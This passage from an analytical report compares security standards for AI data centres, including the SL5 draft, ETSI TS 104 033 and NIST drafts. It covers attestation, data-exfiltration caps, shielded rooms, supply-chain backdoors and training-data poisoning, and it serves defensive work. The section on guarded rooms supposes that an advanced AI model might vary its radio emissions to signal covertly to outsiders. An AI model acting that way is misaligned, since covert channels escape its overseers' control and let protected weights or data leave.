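| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
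| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These levels describe a result, so a developer cannot reach one just by buying a list of products. An attacker's budget is also an imperfect guide to the danger they pose. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, which an SL1 amateur could afford, although inventing the attack took far more skill than an amateur has. Once researchers publish such a method, attackers at lower levels can copy it.

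RAND did not expect every developer to need SL5 immediately. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would give the US government and industry the option of protecting AI systems from the most capable states if this became strategically important. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, whose models a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage.

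### Starting with what takes years

The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit organisation, hosts the task force that wrote the SL5 draft. The task force wants AI developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Six months is too short to construct a shielded building or redesign a chip, so the first revision concentrates on measures with long lead times. According to the draft, chip "security features must be designed into silicon before tapeout," the point at which a finished design goes to the factory.

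Starting there is sensible, but version 0.1 is incomplete, so a developer that met all its requirements would still not have reached SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards, which they plan to map in later revisions.

People who contributed to the draft have a financial interest in it. The acknowledgements name senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to pay for the measures, and the heads of companies that could profit from the measures by selling secure chips or confidential computing. The draft notes that a contribution is not an endorsement.

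### Filling in the blanks in NIST's controls

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US government systems. Many of the controls contain blanks that each organisation has to fill in. An overlay fills in some of these blanks and adds guidance without changing the original text.

One control, for example, reads "Employ a diverse set of information technologies for the following system components," followed by a blank. The SL5 draft fills the blank with the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. Its guidance calls for at least two of these devices in series on each connection, from different manufacturers. If an attacker finds a flaw in one, the other still protects the data.

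An organisation that already follows NIST's catalogue can see immediately what SL5 adds. The SL5 draft is weaker on testing, because it has no assessment procedures for its additions, whereas NIST publishes them for its own controls. For example, the draft calls for "comprehensive tamper protection" on AI chips but leaves the mechanisms to each organisation's risk assessment, so two assessors could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same chip.

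### Requirements for AI chips

The draft's most demanding hardware requirements apply to accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that compute with a protected model's weights.

| Requirement in the SL5 draft | Where current NVIDIA GPUs stand |
|---|---|
| A built-in identity key, and key storage that the host cannot access | The H100 has a unique identity key and derives its attestation key on the chip |
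| Remote attestation, and accelerators that authenticate each other "without host-mediated trust" | GPUs sign reports, but software in the CPU's TEE normally checks them |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls: "The host cannot override these policies even with privileged access" | Blackwell's isolation depends on a TEE in the CPU |
| Encryption of all data on links between accelerators | The H100 leaves NVLink unencrypted when several GPUs work together, but Blackwell encrypts it |
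| Tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted | NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks |
| A valid signature on all code, including each separate operation | Current chips cannot prevent harmful combinations of approved operations |

In the hospital's server, an attacker who defeats the Intel TEE with DDRop can get the decrypted weights without touching the GPU. The SL5 design would take the CPU out of the trusted part of the system. Data would stay encrypted from its origin until it was inside the accelerator, so the same attacker would find only ciphertext in the CPU's memory. The developer would then depend even more on the accelerator's manufacturer.

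The last row of the table concerns what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks. For example, one approved operation might copy data from one part of the GPU's memory to another, and a second might return a result to the host. Both have legitimate uses, but a compromised host could use the first to copy the weights and the second to retrieve the copy.

The draft describes two possible defences. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, firmware on the chip checks that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, a developer can fuse many operations into one larger program and verify that it leaks nothing. Fusing doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it may complicate the developer's software. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether both defences are feasible for training and everyday use, and whether suitable accelerators will exist in time.

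Organisations also have to carry out "continuous attestation verification with tamper-evident logging." The draft doesn't specify how often to check, who should do it or what format to use, although TRACE and the Weight Custody Manifest show what one could look like.

The draft's rules on patching are also weak. An accelerator must accept only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, but an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature. The draft sets no minimum firmware versions or deadlines for raising them, and it doesn't require protection against downgrades. AMD's experience with Fabricked and Mior shows why the next revision needs all three.

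### A cap on outgoing data

The draft uses "enclave" in an unusual sense. A Weight Enclave is a separate network inside one building, rather than a TEE, and it holds the protected models and the machines that need direct access to them. It is part of a larger SL5 Network that has no internet connection. Only tested and signed code may run inside the enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. AI models can carry out less restricted research experiments elsewhere on the SL5 Network.

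A hardware device limits how quickly data can leave the enclave. The draft doesn't specify a rate, but the table shows the tradeoff for a model with 400 gigabytes of weights, about the size of Qwen 3.5. It assumes that a token of text takes up four bytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Text that can leave per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 5.3 minutes | 312 million tokens |
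| 1 megabit per second | 37 days | 31,000 tokens |
| 20 kilobits per second | 5 years | 625 tokens |

An SL5 attacker may spend years on an operation, so a limit that delays theft by 37 days isn't enough by itself. The right limit depends on how long the model will be worth stealing. An attacker who compressed the weights to half their size would need only half the time. The strictest limit in the table might suit a laboratory that uses its model for internal research, but it would rule out a large public service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the outgoing data by removing the model's reasoning from its answers or summarising results before they leave.

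Unlike attestation, the cap doesn't depend on a signature, so an attacker who forges every measurement undetected still can't move the weights out through that connection any faster. Guo and Tomlinson also note briefly that some high-security data centres can limit the rate at their gateways.

The cap also limits how models can be trained. Each enclave must be in a single building, and enclaves at different sites may not connect directly by network. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. By contrast, Guo and Tomlinson describe Microsoft linking data centres at different locations with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could carry updates between sites once a day. They are also asking for evidence on whether long-distance links can be made safe enough to relax the rule.

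### Guarded rooms and vetted staff

The draft's building requirements come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US rules for rooms where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. Every machine on the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, a room with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through two interlocking doors that admit only authorised people. They can't bring in wireless devices, and "two authorized individuals must be present at all times."

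Under the two-person rule, a technician who wanted to install a DDRop board would have to deceive a colleague or recruit one.

Electronic equipment also gives off radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary those signals to communicate with someone outside. Racks that hold protected models therefore need 100 decibels of shielding across a wide range of frequencies, enough to cut a signal's power by a factor of 10 billion. It is still an open question whether every rack needs that much.

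Private companies are less able than governments to vet their staff. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Applicants complete a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, but the company can check their answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this vetting is enough against a state and suggest that governments may have to help, for instance through classified contracts or new legal powers.

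The approval process is a more basic weakness, because a company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that the building meets the rules. This is faster than government approval, but customers and regulators would have to take the company's word. The draft lists the value of such self-certification as unresolved. Any claim to meet SL5 should at least require an outside assessor.

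### Counterfeit and altered parts

Guards can't protect against parts that were altered before they arrived. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, and warn that state attackers may target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors.

Attestation helps against some of these attacks. A counterfeit GPU has no private key that matches a certificate from the real manufacturer, so it fails the check. But attestation can miss an altered memory module, because the genuine processor next to it still produces a valid signature. And if someone adds a backdoor to the accelerator's design in the factory, the manufacturer will issue a certificate for the modified chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a backdoor could "bypass all other security mechanisms."

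The SL5 draft therefore requires several checks outside the chip. Developers have to:

- keep an inventory of suppliers and rank them by how critical their products are;
- extend security requirements to subcontractors;
- buy from lists of approved bidders and manufacturers;
- inspect critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, for example with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

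They must also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests must confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid evidence and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These are among the few requirements in the draft that a laboratory could turn directly into pass-or-fail tests.

Sampling works well for finding a design flaw, because every chip of that design has it, but badly for finding sabotage, which may affect only one part. If one memory module in a delivery of 1,000 contains an interposer, X-raying 100 at random gives a 10% chance of finding it. One altered module in the right server may be all the attacker needs. A developer defending against an SL5 attacker should therefore inspect every module in the machines that hold weights. The draft doesn't specify how many to inspect. Ten of its controls mainly refer the reader to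 NIST SP 800-161, a general guide to supply chain risk.

Thiergart and colleagues treat training data as another supply that an attacker can contaminate. New data has to wait in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags. The developer also records which version of the screening software examined each item, so it can repeat the check when detection improves. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current method reliably detects data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker.

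### ETSI's baseline for ordinary data centres

ETSI's specification covers computing platforms in data centres and at the edge of a network, such as a server in a factory. ETSI (2026) announced it on 2 June as a baseline for platforms that train and run models. In ETSI documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Measure | Verb in the main text |
|---|---|
| Secure boot | Shall |
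| Debug ports disabled after manufacture | Shall |
| No remote login with full administrator rights | Shall |
| Isolated environments for processing models and data | Shall |
| A protected link between CPU and accelerator | Should |
| A check of the model's integrity before it answers | Should |
| Decryption that works only with a designated accelerator | Should |
| A service that records a model's components and protects the record | Should |
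| Remote attestation | None; it appears only in an example and in annexes for information |

The specification requires secure boot: a platform "shall support and implement a secure boot mechanism." But secure boot alone gives a remote customer no evidence, so a cloud provider could conform and the hospital would still have no way to check the provider's server.

The annexes describe a fuller design, with separate roots of trust for the host and the accelerator and a module that handles remote attestation. ETSI's change history suggests that the drafters once meant some of this to be stricter. In January 2026 they moved a clause from the main text into the annex on components, and in March they replaced "shall" with "should" there. They give no reason in the specification, but they may not have wanted to exclude accelerators that lack these features.

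ETSI took the threat model in its 2026 specification unchanged from its *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), which predates TEE.fail by more than two years. The specification controls access through physical ports but contains nothing about devices on the memory bus.

Testing conformance would also be difficult. ETSI provides a form on which a supplier can declare which provisions it supports, but copied it from EN 303 645, a standard for consumer devices such as smart speakers. Several conditions still refer to "the consumer IoT device." ETSI applies the requirements of EN 303 645 as a baseline, yet lists that standard among references that are not required for conformance. ETSI also describes the connections between the platform's internal components as "not directly visible and not testable." A laboratory could test secure boot and the debug ports, but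 it would need a separate test plan for most of the rest.

The specification also shows how a platform can support EN 304 223, ETSI's broader standard for the security of AI models and systems. That standard covers a system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It calls for an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts, logs of user and system actions, and monitoring for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour. A platform can supply the logs and protect them from alteration, but someone else has to decide which changes in a model's behaviour are dangerous.

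### Gaps that NIST found in AI data centres

Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. Their draft is groundwork for later guidelines and contains recommendations, not requirements. They conclude that there is a "lack of established standards, guidelines, and best practices" specific to AI data centres.

The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. NIST plans to address buildings, power and cooling, staff and most supply chain measures in related work. The SL5 draft concentrates on several of those subjects, so a developer could use the two drafts together.

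The threats include Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, like GPUHammer, and attacks on firmware. Guo and Tomlinson pay particular attention to the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely. It can change BIOS settings and install firmware even when the main operating system is off. The Mior attack requires control of the BIOS, so an intruder who took over the controller, and not only a dishonest cloud operator, might gain part of what the attack requires.

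They also describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip passes its factory tests but sometimes makes arithmetic errors. Attestation would not detect this, because the chip is genuine and its firmware is approved. Its signed report would be accurate even if the model's answers were wrong. Repeating some of the work on a different chip could expose the error.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend hardware roots of trust and confidential computing but do not require attestation. They state that confidential computing ensures data stays isolated from data centre operators. That claim is too strong given TEE.fail and DDRop, and it is stronger than what Bartock and colleagues wrote two months earlier.

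Two of the draft's recommendations also conflict. Guo and Tomlinson want data centres to log users' questions and the model's answers so that operators can detect attempts to copy the model. Confidential computing is supposed to hide that same text from operators. The draft doesn't discuss reconciling the two by putting the monitoring inside the attested image.

The draft says operators need custody records that follow training data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights, but it offers no method for producing them. PAL*M and Training Witnesses each cover part of that path, but neither has worked at the scale of the data centres the draft describes.

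### A sample policy without a patch check

Bartock and colleagues present their report as a demonstration of one possible design. The encrypted model predicts a patient's risk of diabetes from eight numbers, such as age and blood pressure. The model runs on a CPU, so the report doesn't need to cover GPU attestation. The report also doesn't discuss physical attacks.

The text makes an explicit promise about patches. It says that the key broker releases the key only if the machine uses Intel TDX and its trusted components are current. But the policy printed in the report contains this line:

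`"enforce_tcb_upto_date": false`

TCB stands for trusted computing base, the hardware and software on which the TEE's security depends. With this setting, the policy doesn't require the machine to be up to date. The printed policy also contains no measurement of the software, although the report's main text explains that a relying party can demand particular measurements. The policy therefore doesn't distinguish the approved program from a modified one in another TDX machine.

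These may be shortcuts for a demonstration, like the passwords in plain files that the authors warn readers not to copy. But administrators often begin with a published example, so the final version should enforce current patches and include at least one approved measurement.

The accompanying script tests only the case where everything works. It never checks whether the broker refuses an outdated machine or altered software, whereas OPAQUE's small example for the Weight Custody Manifest does test for refusal. Such a test would have revealed the mistake in the policy.

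### The duty that US law creates

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 is the binding counterpart to these voluntary texts. Its title refers to "physical and cybersecurity procurement requirements" for AI systems. The entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), gives 18 December 2025 as the date of enactment.

The bill, as quoted in Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025), requires the defence secretary to develop a framework for implementing "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices" for the AI that the section covers. The framework would affect suppliers once the department wrote it into its contracts.

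*Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group that supports the provision, lists what the framework has to cover, including risks from staff and supply chains, tampering, theft of systems and data, incident reporting and an evaluation of commercial platforms. Attestation is not on the list. The department could satisfy an item such as "tampering" with signed hardware evidence or with written procedures, which are much easier to ignore.

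The framework must also weigh costs against benefits and consider the risk of slowing progress. Shielded rooms and two-person access would be hard to justify on these grounds for most military software, but could be justified for a model that a rival state badly wanted. The SL5 draft would be fairly easy to adopt in such cases because it builds on NIST's controls, and its authors plan to map it to Impact Level 6, the defence department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information.

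### What component certificates cover

A developer can buy tested parts before there is a complete AI standard, because three existing schemes cover some of the components that attestation depends on.

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that store keys and encrypt data. Laboratories test a module against one of four levels. At Level 3, a device with a removable cover must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens it. The SL5 draft requires Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. The draft also leaves open whether this is enough against a state attacker, since government users have access to encryptors that meet a higher standard set by the US National Security Agency.

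A FIPS certificate covers only what is inside the module's boundary. A signing program can be certified at Level 1, which requires no physical protection for the server that runs it, so the certificate does not show that the program is protected against TEE.fail. The certificate also applies only to a particular version, so an operator who installs an urgent fix may have to run uncertified code until a laboratory has tested it.

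Similarly, a Common Criteria certificate for a TPM covers the chip's protection of its keys and registers, but not the server firmware that sends it measurements. If the protection profile assumes that the owner keeps attackers away from the machine, the certificate gives little assurance when the owner is the suspected attacker.

The Open Compute Project, in which large data centre operators share hardware designs, runs a firmware review scheme called S.A.F.E. An approved security company examines a vendor's code and signs a short public report that includes the hash of the version it reviewed. The report shows that an outsider has reviewed the firmware, which a measurement alone can't show. Each update changes the hash and needs a new review. The scheme can't fix a weakness in the chip's memory encryption, which is part of the hardware.

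A server built entirely from certified parts can still be insecure. Its TPM, encryptor and firmware might each have a valid certificate, but the operator might attach a GPU with confidential mode switched off. A standard for AI systems should accept these certificates as evidence about the parts and also require a separate test of the assembled server, including an attempt to substitute another GPU.

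### The four documents compared

The table shows which measures each text requires, which it only recommends or describes, and which it omits. None of the texts specifies how a laboratory should test a model's behaviour under stress, so a buyer needs a separate behavioural standard.

| Item | SL5 standard | ETSI TS 104 033 | NIST SP 800-239 | NIST IR 8320E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Required in accelerators that handle protected weights | Secure boot required; a hardware root of trust appears only in an example and annexes | Recommended | Uses Intel's |
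| CPU and GPU attestation | Required for accelerators; CPUs left to other standards | Only in an example and annexes | Silent | Demonstrated for the CPU; silent on GPUs |
| Physical attack | Tamper protection, shielding and guarded rooms required | Control of physical ports required; silent on memory interposers | Names tampering as a risk; leaves buildings to other work | Silent |
| Patch status | Signed firmware required; silent on minimum versions and deadlines | Silent, apart from update provisions in the consumer-device baseline | Silent on minimum versions | Required in the text; switched off in the sample policy |
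| Training provenance | Records of data screening required; silent on proof of training | A protected record of the model's components recommended | Calls for custody records; gives no method | Silent |
| Behaviour under stress | Silent on tests of the model | Detection of attacks on running models recommended; silent on tests | Filters and monitoring recommended; silent on tests | Silent |
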